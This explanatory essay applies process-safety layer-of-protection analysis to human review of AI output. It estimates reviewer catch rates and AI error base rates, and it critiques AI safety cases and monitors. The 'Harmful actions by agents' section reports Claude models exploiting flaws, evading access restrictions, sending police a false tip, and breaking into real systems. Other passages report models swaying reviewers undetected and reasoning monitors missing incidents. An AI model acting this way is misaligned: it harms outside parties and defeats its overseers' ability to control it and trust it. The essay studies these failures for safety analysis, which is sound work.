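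4. It multiplies the initiating frequency by each layer's probability of failure, and by the probability of any outside conditions that the accident requires, such as calm weather or a source of ignition.
5. It adds up the results for all the initiating events and compares the total with the criterion for that severity. If the total is too high, the team adds or improves a layer.

Suppose the weekly error is to open the wrong valve. The alarm and the operator's response to it fail one time in ten, the automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, and one overflow in ten leads to an explosion. With 0.52 errors per year, the explosion frequency is 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000052 per year, or about one in 19,000 years. This is within the range that the Leadership Group's risk matrix treats as tolerable if ALARP for an explosion that kills 11 to 50 people, which is between one in 10,000 and one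 in ten million per year. Without credit for the operator, the frequency would be about one in 1,900 years, which is above that range.

The formula in the last section is a LOPA with one layer. N × p is the initiating frequency, h is an outside condition, and 1 − c × d × r is the probability that the layer fails.

### The customary credit of 0.1

In this example, 0.1 is the lowest probability of operator failure that the depot could assume without a special assessment. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) quotes the rule from IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, that a company may claim up to a tenfold risk reduction for an operator's response to an alarm without designing the system to the standard's full requirements. Chemical companies use the same figure. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*,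 which Stack and Delanoy presented at an American Institute of Chemical Engineers conference, describes a Dow Chemical tool for judging whether an operator's response deserves one credit, meaning a probability of failure of 0.1. The tool does not cover claims of two credits.

The figure of 0.1 is the boundary where SIL 1 begins, so it is a cap on what a company may claim, not a measured error rate. It also applies to the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve. A company can't claim a better figure for the chain even if the operator fails only one time in 50, and time pressure can justify a worse one.

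Under the strict conditions in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, an operator must always be present, must have practised a written response, and must have time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan and act before the situation is beyond recovery. The alarm must be high priority and stand out from the others. The company also needs ways to show that performance hasn't deteriorated, including observed practical tests.

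A company that wants more than a tenfold credit has to assess the human part formally, covering each of those four steps. Even then, the Leadership Group agrees with an engineering users' association that nobody should claim SIL 2 or higher for a safety function that includes an operator's response, which limits the credit to a hundredfold reduction. The software company needed that full hundredfold reduction from its reviewers. With the ordinary tenfold credit, 100 of its 1,000 harmful changes would escape each year, ten times its tolerance, and it would need another independent layer that stopped nine in ten of those.

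### Counting the same person twice

Two layers that each have a 0.1 probability of failure reduce risk a hundredfold only if they fail independently. Under the simplest version of the Leadership Group's method, a person whose error starts the accident gets no credit for responding correctly to the alarm that follows. If the operator who opened the wrong valve also answers the alarm, the depot in the example loses its tenfold reduction in risk. An operator's checks on their own work count towards their basic reliability, not as a second layer.

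By the same rule, if a programmer gives a coding agent a faulty instruction and then approves the resulting code, that approval gets no credit as a check against the faulty instruction. A second approval by the same programmer wouldn't get any either.

HSE has been strict about when it accepts credit for a human check. Colin Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, helped write the Leadership Group's guidance. His paper *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016) lists cases in which HSE would reject the credit, including when operators act through equipment that belongs to another protection layer, depend on the ordinary control system's sensor, or have other demands on their time. The last condition would rule out most people who review AI output, since they usually have other work.

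### Review is harder than answering an alarm

An alarm tells the operator that something is wrong, but a reviewer of AI output normally has to find the problem in material that looks fine. The closest equivalent at a fuel depot is a cross-check, where one person verifies another's work, and cross-checks have no customary credit. The Leadership Group warns that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. It asks the company to explain in writing how the checker will succeed where the first person failed, and to claim no credit if it can't. Informal checks get no significant credit even if they help, because nobody is obliged to keep doing them. The tenfold credit is therefore generous as a default for AI review, and a developer that wants to use it should have evidence about its own reviewers.

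General figures for human error are a poor substitute for that evidence. The Energy Institute cites a review for HSE that identified 72 methods of human reliability analysis, none of them conclusively validated. The Institute also gives the example of a simple task that people get wrong once in 10,000 attempts under ideal laboratory conditions, but once in ten when stressed or distracted. A figure from a published table could be wrong by a factor of a thousand if the analyst ignored the working conditions.

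Chambers describes how fuel depots changed after Buncefield. Previously, operators both controlled the filling of tanks and provided the protection against overfilling. They still do both, but an electromechanical system now provides a final layer of protection.

### What AI safety cases tolerate

AI developers have mostly based their thresholds on what a model can do. Google DeepMind tests models against "critical capability levels" for misuse, misalignment and AI research under its Frontier Safety Framework, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Anthropic's safety levels work similarly. The second level covers models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, according to the definition quoted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). That paper also examines a published template for a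 safety case on cyberattacks, whose main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but neither a threshold nor the word "unacceptable" gives the value of T needed to calculate how reliable reviewers must be.

The tender-evaluation case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* does state a numerical limit of 5% on inconsistency between evaluators. Two human evaluators traditionally assess government tenders and discuss any discrepancies, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. Researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. The AI–human pairs were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, which met the limit, compared with an average of 3.0% for the human pairs. The researchers concluded that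 it was safe to adopt the AI-based process alongside the existing one or as a partial replacement for it.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200, so it is no evidence that the new arrangement is better. The margin below 5% is also narrower than it looks. If each tender gave a single result, agree or disagree, six disagreements in 200 would have an upper 95% confidence limit of about 5.8%. The researchers used a resampling method, which can produce a lower limit, and they may have compared several scores per tender.

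A larger sample still wouldn't reveal the errors that both evaluators make, and these could be common. Suppose each evaluator simply accepts or rejects a tender. If the two have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the tenders, then

disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

A disagreement rate of 2.8% could mean that each evaluator is wrong 1.4% of the time and never on the same tender, or that each is wrong 11.4% of the time and both are wrong on 10% of tenders. In the second case, one tender in ten gets the wrong decision and nobody notices, because the evaluators only discuss tenders they disagree on. The disagreement rate therefore can't provide the estimate of b that the safety case needs.

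This could get worse when an agency uses the system. The evaluators in the trial worked independently, but in practice the AI is supposed to give the human structured assessments and justifications. A human who reads those first will probably agree with the AI more often, which would lower the inconsistency rate even if the decisions were no better.

Tender scores have no definitive right answers, so the researchers measured agreement and claimed only that the new process was no worse than the old one. The test had some value, because a high disagreement rate would have refuted that claim. But some tender errors are clear-cut, such as a bid that lacks a mandatory certificate, and the researchers could have planted such errors in their synthetic tenders.

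### The review of DeepMind's case

Six external reviewers, working about one day a week for three months, examined DeepMind's scheming safety case and built a counter-argument around its vague account of human oversight. DeepMind had not said who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop it, how quickly they can intervene, or how they escalate a problem. Under LOPA, this oversight would earn no credit as a protection layer, because nobody could check whether it was effective, independent or auditable.

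The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's comparison between AI systems and human employees. AI systems work faster than employees and may produce more output than people can review. They can also persuade the people reviewing their work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. That test measured influence on decisions, so it doesn't directly measure how often reviewers miss harmful output. Still, a safeguard that failed this often would fall far short of the customary credit, which requires at most one failure in ten.

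DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Its safety case had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses the reviewers raised, including that people might trust AI more than human colleagues and oversee it less closely to save money, but DeepMind still expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers want developers to publish, for each hazard, a maximum tolerable probability of harm per deployment period and to show that the remaining risk is below it.

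### Confidence in the argument itself

A safety case can include a number and be wrong about it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. If a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times in 20 predicts a sunny day, that record justifies 95% confidence in the prediction. Similarly, a company might have only 80% confidence in the claim that its reviewers detect at least 99% of harmful changes.

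They tested two ways to calculate this confidence on a small part of a cyberattack safety case. That part argued that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, and it had seven components that all had to hold. One method multiplies the confidence levels for the components together. The other adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from one. Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With less favourable illustrative values, the first method gave 20% and the second gave zero.

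Review-based safety arguments have the same problem. If an argument depends on seven estimates, such as the base rate, coverage and detection rate, and the developer is 95% confident in each, multiplying those confidence levels gives only 70% confidence that all seven are right.

This arithmetic can be too pessimistic because it treats the components as independent, although a company with good monitoring may well be good at responding too. It also penalises thoroughness, because splitting a vague step into three explicit ones adds doubts to the total. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the underlying method, recommend such figures mainly for less critical systems. Barrett's team also tried having a panel of language models assign the probabilities in place of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models that agree may share the same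 mistake, as with the tender evaluators.

### Do numerical tolerances suit AI harms?

One objection is that nobody could show that a system meets the strictest tolerances. DeepMind's external reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from outside. They still ask for numerical targets, together with other kinds of evidence. Chambers says that engineers in the process industries who concentrate on estimating human reliability can neglect the barriers that would make human error less dangerous. The Energy Institute warns that people come to treat a rough estimate as the true risk once they forget its caveats.

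The established limits also mostly concern deaths. Even for fuel depots, Britain has no national criteria for financial or reputational risk, so companies decide whether to set any. There is no official limit for leaked prescriptions or unfair tender decisions. A company can set its own, as the pharmacy did with its £10,000 a month, but that is a business judgement that outsiders may dispute.

DeepMind has argued that society, and not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. The external reviewers answered that without an agreed definition, the developer must at least say what its safety case covers. They defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The British nuclear industry faced a similar dispute in the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station,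 recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and it did. Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. Publishing a number gave people something specific to argue about. An AI developer could also publish a number without claiming that it was the right one.

The case for using numbers seems strong for frequent, countable harms, such as faulty code or wrong doses, because a company can collect data on them. For rare catastrophes, a tolerance is still useful for showing when human review is not enough. Suppose an AI system would cause ten accidents a year, each killing 50 people, if nobody stopped them. Meeting HSE's criterion of one such accident in 5,000 years would require a 50,000-fold reduction. Under the Leadership Group's ceiling, human responders could provide at most a 100-fold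 reduction, so other safeguards would have to provide the remaining 500-fold reduction.

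## How often do AI systems produce harmful output?

The required reduction factor depends on the base rate of harmful items as well as the tolerance. Published rates of bad AI output range from more than half of all outputs to about one in 100 million. Much of this variation arises because researchers differed in what they counted, which tasks they chose and how they looked for problems, so a developer usually has to convert a published rate before using it in the formula.

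### Flaws in AI-written code

Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, gives models 80 coding tasks that each have a secure and an insecure solution. Models wrote the insecure one 45% of the time in the first round, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). A year later the figure was about 44%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote insecure code on 32% of the tasks. Nearly all the code compiled, so compiling it would not have exposed the flaws.

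In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked seven models for security-critical code, such as a function that reads a list of numbers into memory. They checked the code with their own company's tool, which tries to prove that some input would trigger a fault. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 prompts, each associated with one of nine known weaknesses.

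Other researchers have studied code that was not selected for its security risks. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares about 500,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from public GitHub projects with versions that three models wrote from the functions' descriptions. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI solutions to programming-competition problems. Surikov also cites a survey by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools.

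| Source | Models | Unit | Method | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Over 100 in 2025; 11 new ones in 2026 | Security-sensitive task | Veracode's tests | 45%, then 44% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Output for a security-critical prompt | Formal analysis and pattern matching | 48% to 62% |
| Surikov | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Output for a prompt tied to a known weakness | Two code scanners | 46% to 69% |
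| Schreiber and Tippe | Various | AI-attributed file | Search for known types of weakness | 12.1% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | Function | One code scanner | Python 6% to 8%; Java 6% to 20% |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 Coder | C++ program that compiled | Memory and arithmetic checks while running | 9% to 10% |

Newer models have replaced many of these, but a newer model doesn't necessarily write safer code. In Surikov's test, 47% of Sonnet 4.6's first drafts had no detected flaws, compared with 35% of Sonnet 5's.

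### Why tests give higher rates than ordinary use

Every Veracode task includes a security decision, but many changes in an ordinary project don't. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake on a web page has no opportunity to choose an insecure way of storing passwords. If s is the share of ordinary changes that involve such a decision, and q is the failure rate on those changes, then the base rate for this kind of flaw is

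p = s × q

Veracode's test measures q, the share of changes involving a security decision that introduce a vulnerability. With q at 44%, p, the share of all changes that introduce one, would be 22% if half of all changes involved a security decision, and 0.44% if one in 100 did.

The value of q also depends on the mix of tasks. Blain and Noiseux used 100 prompts from each of five categories, and their overall rate of 55.8% is the average of the five. The models produced flawed code for 87% of the prompts on integer arithmetic but only 25% of those on cryptography. A different mix could have given any overall rate between these two. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports an 85% failure rate for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run their own script in another user's browser.

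The 12.1% from GitHub is closer to ordinary use, but it may underestimate p. Developers may have reviewed and repaired some of the code before publishing it, so the survey partly measures errors that got past review. It also covers only files that can be traced to an AI tool, and these may differ from other AI-generated files.

The rate of flawed output also depends on the instructions a model receives. Veracode's headline rate is for models that received no security guidance. When Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow good security practice, the flawed share fell only from 64.8% to 60.8% on a subset of 50 prompts. Surikov cites much larger reductions from more specific prompts, including one of 94.5%. In Surikov's own experiment, the models repaired their drafts using scanner results, and the share with detected flaws fell to between 25% and 35%. That range is probably optimistic,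 because Surikov used the same scanners to guide the repairs and to grade them.

A company whose agents repair their code before submitting it should use the rate of harmful output after the repair, because its reviewers see the repaired code. A published rate for the model without the repair step could be several times too high.

### The method of finding flaws

Two methods can give very different flaw rates for the same code. Blain and Noiseux's tool reported flaws in 64.8% of 250 outputs, while two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%. Cotroneo and colleagues relied on Semgrep, so their rates of 6% to 20% may be far too low. However, Blain and Noiseux have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary scanners miss many flaws.

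Mahmud and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, also found that whether people or models wrote safer code depended on the method used to test it. When they ran the programs with checks for memory and arithmetic errors, 9.3% of the AI-written programs failed, compared with 2.6% of the human-written ones. These percentages include programs that could not fail because they had no test inputs. Among programs with inputs, the rates were 15.5% and 4.3%. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that searches systematically for inputs that cause a fault. Among the programs for which it gave a conclusive result, it found violations in 57% of the AI-written ones and 60% of the human-written ones.

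A company that knows how often its own programmers' changes have caused incidents could start from that rate and adjust it for AI. Mahmud and colleagues found that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of a runtime violation, after allowing for code length and test results. In the GitHub functions, the share with flaws was 3% to 44% higher for AI than for humans in Python, and 2 to 6.5 times as high in Java.

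The human-written Python and ChatGPT's code also had different kinds of flaws. About half of the security issues in the human-written code were failures to check for unusual conditions. ChatGPT's code had far fewer of those but six times as many command injection flaws, which can let an attacker run commands on the server. A company that adjusted only the total number of incidents would miss this difference in severity.

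### Lines, functions and whole changes

If reviewers receive whole code changes, a rate per function or per file is in the wrong unit for the formula.

If 8% of functions have a flaw, as with ChatGPT's Python, a change with five functions has a 34% chance of containing at least one flaw. A change with fifteen functions, or about 100 lines at the average length of ChatGPT's functions, has a 71% chance. These chances are correct only if flaws are independent. If flaws cluster in the same changes, fewer changes are flawed, but those changes have more flaws each.

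The unit of measurement can also affect how models compare with people. Qwen's Python functions had flaws about as often as human ones (5.7% and 5.6%), but they averaged 4.5 lines, while the human ones averaged 12.7. Per 1,000 lines, Qwen produced about 12.8 flawed functions and people about 4.4. Comparing per function seems fairer if both versions do the same job. If the shorter version leaves out part of the job, such as error handling, someone will have to add it later, and that code may also have flaws.

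### From a test rate to harmful changes per year

The software company's agents submit 100,000 changes a year, and the company tolerates ten harmful escapes. If 5% of the changes involve a security decision like those in Veracode's tasks, and the agents fail on 44% of these, they produce 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.44 = 2,200 flawed changes a year. Applying the 44% to all the changes would give 44,000.

Some flaws cause no harm because they are in code that an attacker can't reach. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that people review every change and fix every flaw they detect.

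| Share of flaws that are exploitable | Harmful changes per year | Required reduction factor (k) | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,200 | 220 | 99.5% |
| 45% | 990 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 95.5% |
| 1% | 22 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 0.22 | No review needed |

The 1% base rate in the earlier example corresponds roughly to the 45% row. A company that doesn't know whether 1% or 45% of its flaws are exploitable can't say whether its reviewers need to catch about half of them or 99%.

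*Broken by Default* offers some evidence about this share. Blain and Noiseux's tool proved that a fault-triggering input exists for 1,055 of the 3,500 outputs, or 30%, and for a little over half of the flawed ones. They also triggered six of the seven selected flaws they tried.

Their typical example is code that reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the total exceeds the largest number that fits in 32 bits and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for over a billion numbers. But an attacker would need a way to make the program use that value of n. The proof also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but most modern computers would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where it wouldn't wrap around. The share that attackers could exploit is therefore probably lower than the share with a proof, perhaps much lower.

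The company can include exploitability in p, by counting only exploitable flaws as harmful, or in h, the chance that an escaped error causes harm. If it does both, it will underestimate the risk.

### Harmful advice

For advice, the base rate depends on what the graders count as harm. The clinicians in Chen and colleagues' experiment judged potential harm, so a draft that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin would count as harmful even if the patient never took it. A base rate based on potential harm needs a separate estimate of h. A rate based on actual injuries already includes h, but it will be too low if nurses corrected some of the drafts before patients saw them.

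The hospital deployment that Chen and colleagues cite produced 115 actively harmful recommendations. The base rate depends on the total number of recommendations. It would be 11.5% if the total were 1,000 and about 0.1% if it were 100,000. A count of actively harmful advice may also leave out harmful omissions, such as a reply to a patient with chest pain that doesn't mention calling an ambulance. The 150 cases that Chen and colleagues reran don't provide a base rate either, because all of them contained an error.

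A clinic could measure its own rate by having clinicians grade a random sample of unedited drafts with the patient's record open. They would need a written definition of each level of harm, including harm from omissions. If they found five harmful drafts in 500, the estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. The required reduction factor would have the same roughly sevenfold uncertainty.

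### Harmful actions by agents

An agent's harmful output may be an action that takes effect before anyone reads about it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web access. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

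Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. Cases like these show that agents take harmful actions, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many opportunities they had to do so.

Monitoring can show how often AI systems produce harmful output. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that an AI monitor had checked tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. If there were 20 million records, that would be about one alert per 20,000 records. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

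*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, lists similar results from Anthropic's monitoring, which found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions and unauthorised data transfers in under 0.0002%. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If each session had 200, a rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 2% of sessions contained an attempt to get around a restriction.

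The gap between tests and ordinary use is even larger for agents than for code. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. There are at least three ways to express how often this kind of behaviour occurs:

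| What the rate is measured on | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 in a test that recreated parts of the incidents | Severely harmful action about 80% of the time |
| Records of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic first thought might have had internet access | 3 incidents in 141,000, or 1 in 47,000 |
| All the records that Anthropic later searched | 4 incidents in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million |

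The test rate is about 100 million times the rate across all records, and both could be accurate. The 80% applies when a model has a hacking task that it can't complete within the rules. Such situations are very rare among the 481 million records, in most of which the model probably had no reason to attack anything. It would be wrong to use 80% for a company whose agents summarise documents, or one in 120 million for a company that runs hacking exercises.

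### Why a flag rate isn't a base rate

The records that a monitor flags include false alarms and leave out the harmful records that it misses. If the monitor checks everything, detects a share d of harmful records and flags a share f of harmless ones, then

flag rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The base rate can be lower or higher than the flag rate, depending on what share of alerts are real and what share of harmful records the monitor detects. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts on 20 million records. If 800 are false alarms or deliberate tests, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful records, there are about 210 harmful records. If 900 are real but the monitor detects only 10% of harmful records, there are 9,000. The flag rate is the same in both cases, but the base rate is about 43 times as high in the second.

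Monitors raise false alarms and also miss real misbehavior. OpenAI lets users resume a session if its monitor paused it by mistake. When the company replayed sessions in which a model had misbehaved, its improved monitor still missed some of the actions, though OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. At Anthropic, monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

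A flag rate can far overstate the rate of severe harm. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%. Claude then examined those records and found only the four known incidents at that level of severity, or one for every 2.3 million flagged records.

To estimate the base rate from flags, a developer needs to know how many flags are correct, which requires people to read the flagged records, and how many harmful records went unflagged. The second number is harder to estimate. In the example with 9,000 harmful records, the monitor would miss nine in ten, leaving 8,100 among almost 20 million unflagged records, or about one in 2,500. Someone who read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged records would have a 67% chance of finding nothing harmful.

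### Rare severe harm

A developer can have millions of records and still not know the rate of severe harm. With only a handful of known events, chance alone makes the estimate very uncertain, and finding no events only puts an upper limit on the rate. The search may also miss events. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of records with internet access, which included one of the four incidents.

Past records may also come from the wrong conditions. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its tests before release gave no warning of the incidents. A new model can also behave differently. In the recreated scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. However, the newer models took these actions only after correctly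 stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better or worse in a real one.

Uncertainty about p carries over to k. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a year and tolerates a 1% chance that an agent attacks an outside system, or about 0.01 expected attacks. If p were one in 120 million, the company would expect 0.008 attacks a year without review, so k would be about 0.8 and the safety case wouldn't depend on human reviewers for this hazard. If p were one in 47,000, it would expect 21 attacks, k would be about 2,100, and reviewers would have to stop 99.95% of them. That 2,100-fold reduction is far more than the hundredfold reduction the Process Safety Leadership Group would allow for a human response.

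The company would learn little about which rate applies from more records of ordinary work, unless it knew how often its agents would face a situation like the one in the exercises. Preventing the situation may be easier. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

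## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In experiments where the researchers knew how many errors an AI's work contained, human reviewers have usually caught fewer than half of the errors. Catching fewer than half cuts the risk by less than a factor of two. The pharmacy needed a fourfold reduction, and the software company needed a hundredfold one.

A company's review log leaves out the errors that reviewers missed, so researchers plant errors or collect AI outputs they already know are wrong, then count how many of the errors reviewers catch.

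If humans review every case, the reduction factor is 1 / (1 − catch rate), so the tenfold reduction customarily credited to a human response corresponds to a catch rate of 90%.

### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment published in October 2026, comes closest to the software company's situation. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Each person got two tasks of each of these kinds:

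- **Correct code**, which met all the requirements.
- **A silent defect**, where the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements.
- **A visible failure**, where the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their code, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done.

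Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, reducing the number of these defects by a factor of about 1.7. If the software company's reviewers did equally well on its 1,000 harmful changes a year, about 606 would escape, compared with the ten that the company tolerates.

Participants had to both notice and fix a defect to resolve it, so the 39% is a catch rate, d × r. Judging from the logs, they noticed roughly 32 of the 71 defects and fixed 28 of those, so d was about 45% and r about 88%. Even if they had fixed every defect they noticed, the reduction factor would have been only 1.8.

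Participants did not recognise the other 39 defects. In six cases, they ran only the compulsory checks. In 23, their only further checks were general ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested a real requirement that the agent hadn't broken. In the last five, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it.

A billing task shows the difference between a general check and a useful one. The agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this defect, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved the defect. Only one of 12 resolved a defect in a class timetable task, where the agent had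 written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the program merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped.

The reduction factor was therefore 4 for the billing defect and 1.1 for the timetable defect. A different set of six tasks could have produced an average far from 39%, and the researchers say their overall result is specific to the defects they sampled.

Programmers more skilled in Python also resolved more of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the last figure is only eight of 14 defects, from seven programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

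### Confidence, feedback and warnings

Reviewers were about as confident in their bad approvals as in their good ones, so their confidence would be almost useless in a safety case as evidence that the code was sound. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve (79%). On the timetable task, which almost everyone got wrong, average confidence was 4.08.

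Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they resolved.

The resolution rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did some extra checking about as often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Telling reviewers what they missed may therefore improve their work. But participants had also learned that the experiment contained hidden defects, a clue that programmers at work don't have. One participant who had failed a first-round task said it suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

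A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. The pattern justifies a larger experiment, but a safety case shouldn't rely on it yet.

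The headline figure is also uncertain. Even if the 71 outcomes were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 51%, or a reduction factor between 1.4 and 2.0. They weren't fully independent, because each person contributed two.

### Judging what the AI says its code does

Some researchers have suggested that programmers could review AI-written assertions, which are shorter than the code itself. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Once a person has checked the assertion, the computer can test the program against it.

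Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether each of ten assertions was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made these errors in earlier research, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' ability to invent realistic ones, though both models are now old.

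The programmers recognised 49.0% of the wrong assertions, a reduction factor of about 2, but they also rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. Rejecting 26% of all assertions at random would have caught 26% of the wrong ones, so the programmers' judgement added only 23 percentage points.

Few companies could accept false alarms on a quarter of harmless changes. In the simple signal detection model that Gan and Gan use, if reviewers with these two rates became lenient enough to flag only 5% of correct assertions, they would catch about 15% of the wrong ones. This conversion is rough because it treats 86 people and 26 programming problems as one reviewer and one kind of item. But it shows why a 49% catch rate would be hard to match in a workplace that can't tolerate many false alarms.

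As in the agent experiment, some errors were far harder to spot than others. One function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it looked plausible but rejected some correct answers when an input list contained duplicates. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

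Confidence was again about 4 on a five-point scale, whether people were right or wrong. Plain English explanations didn't help overall. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. Coding agents usually submit a written summary with their changes, and an incomplete summary could affect reviewers similarly.

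In both programming experiments, people spent longer on the errors they caught than on the ones they missed. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 when they accepted one. In the agent experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on the ones they didn't. Some of the extra time is probably a result of the catch, because someone who has noticed a problem needs time to confirm and repair it. A minimum reading time therefore might not raise the catch rate.

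### Thirty-six errors in a research paper

Reviewers do much worse when the item is large. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that plan and run computational research and save a record of every step. A scientist can ask an "audit agent", an AI assistant that can read those records but not change them, how the system reached a result.

To test the assistant, the researchers produced a paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and used language models to falsify parts of it. They discarded duplicates, the easiest errors, and errors nobody could plausibly find in the time available, leaving 36. Eight people each had one hour to review the paper. Four had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the system's records and the audit agent.

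Of the four without the assistant, one found one of the 36 errors and the other three found none. Their average was 0.25 errors, which is a catch rate of 0.7% and a reduction factor of about 1.01. With the assistant, the average was 3.5 errors, which is a catch rate of 9.7% and a reduction factor of about 1.1.

A 14-fold increase in errors caught reduced the average number missed by only 9%, from 35.75 to 32.5. The increase may matter a great deal to a scientist deciding whether to trust a paper, but a safety case that cited it without the miss rate would badly understate the remaining risk.

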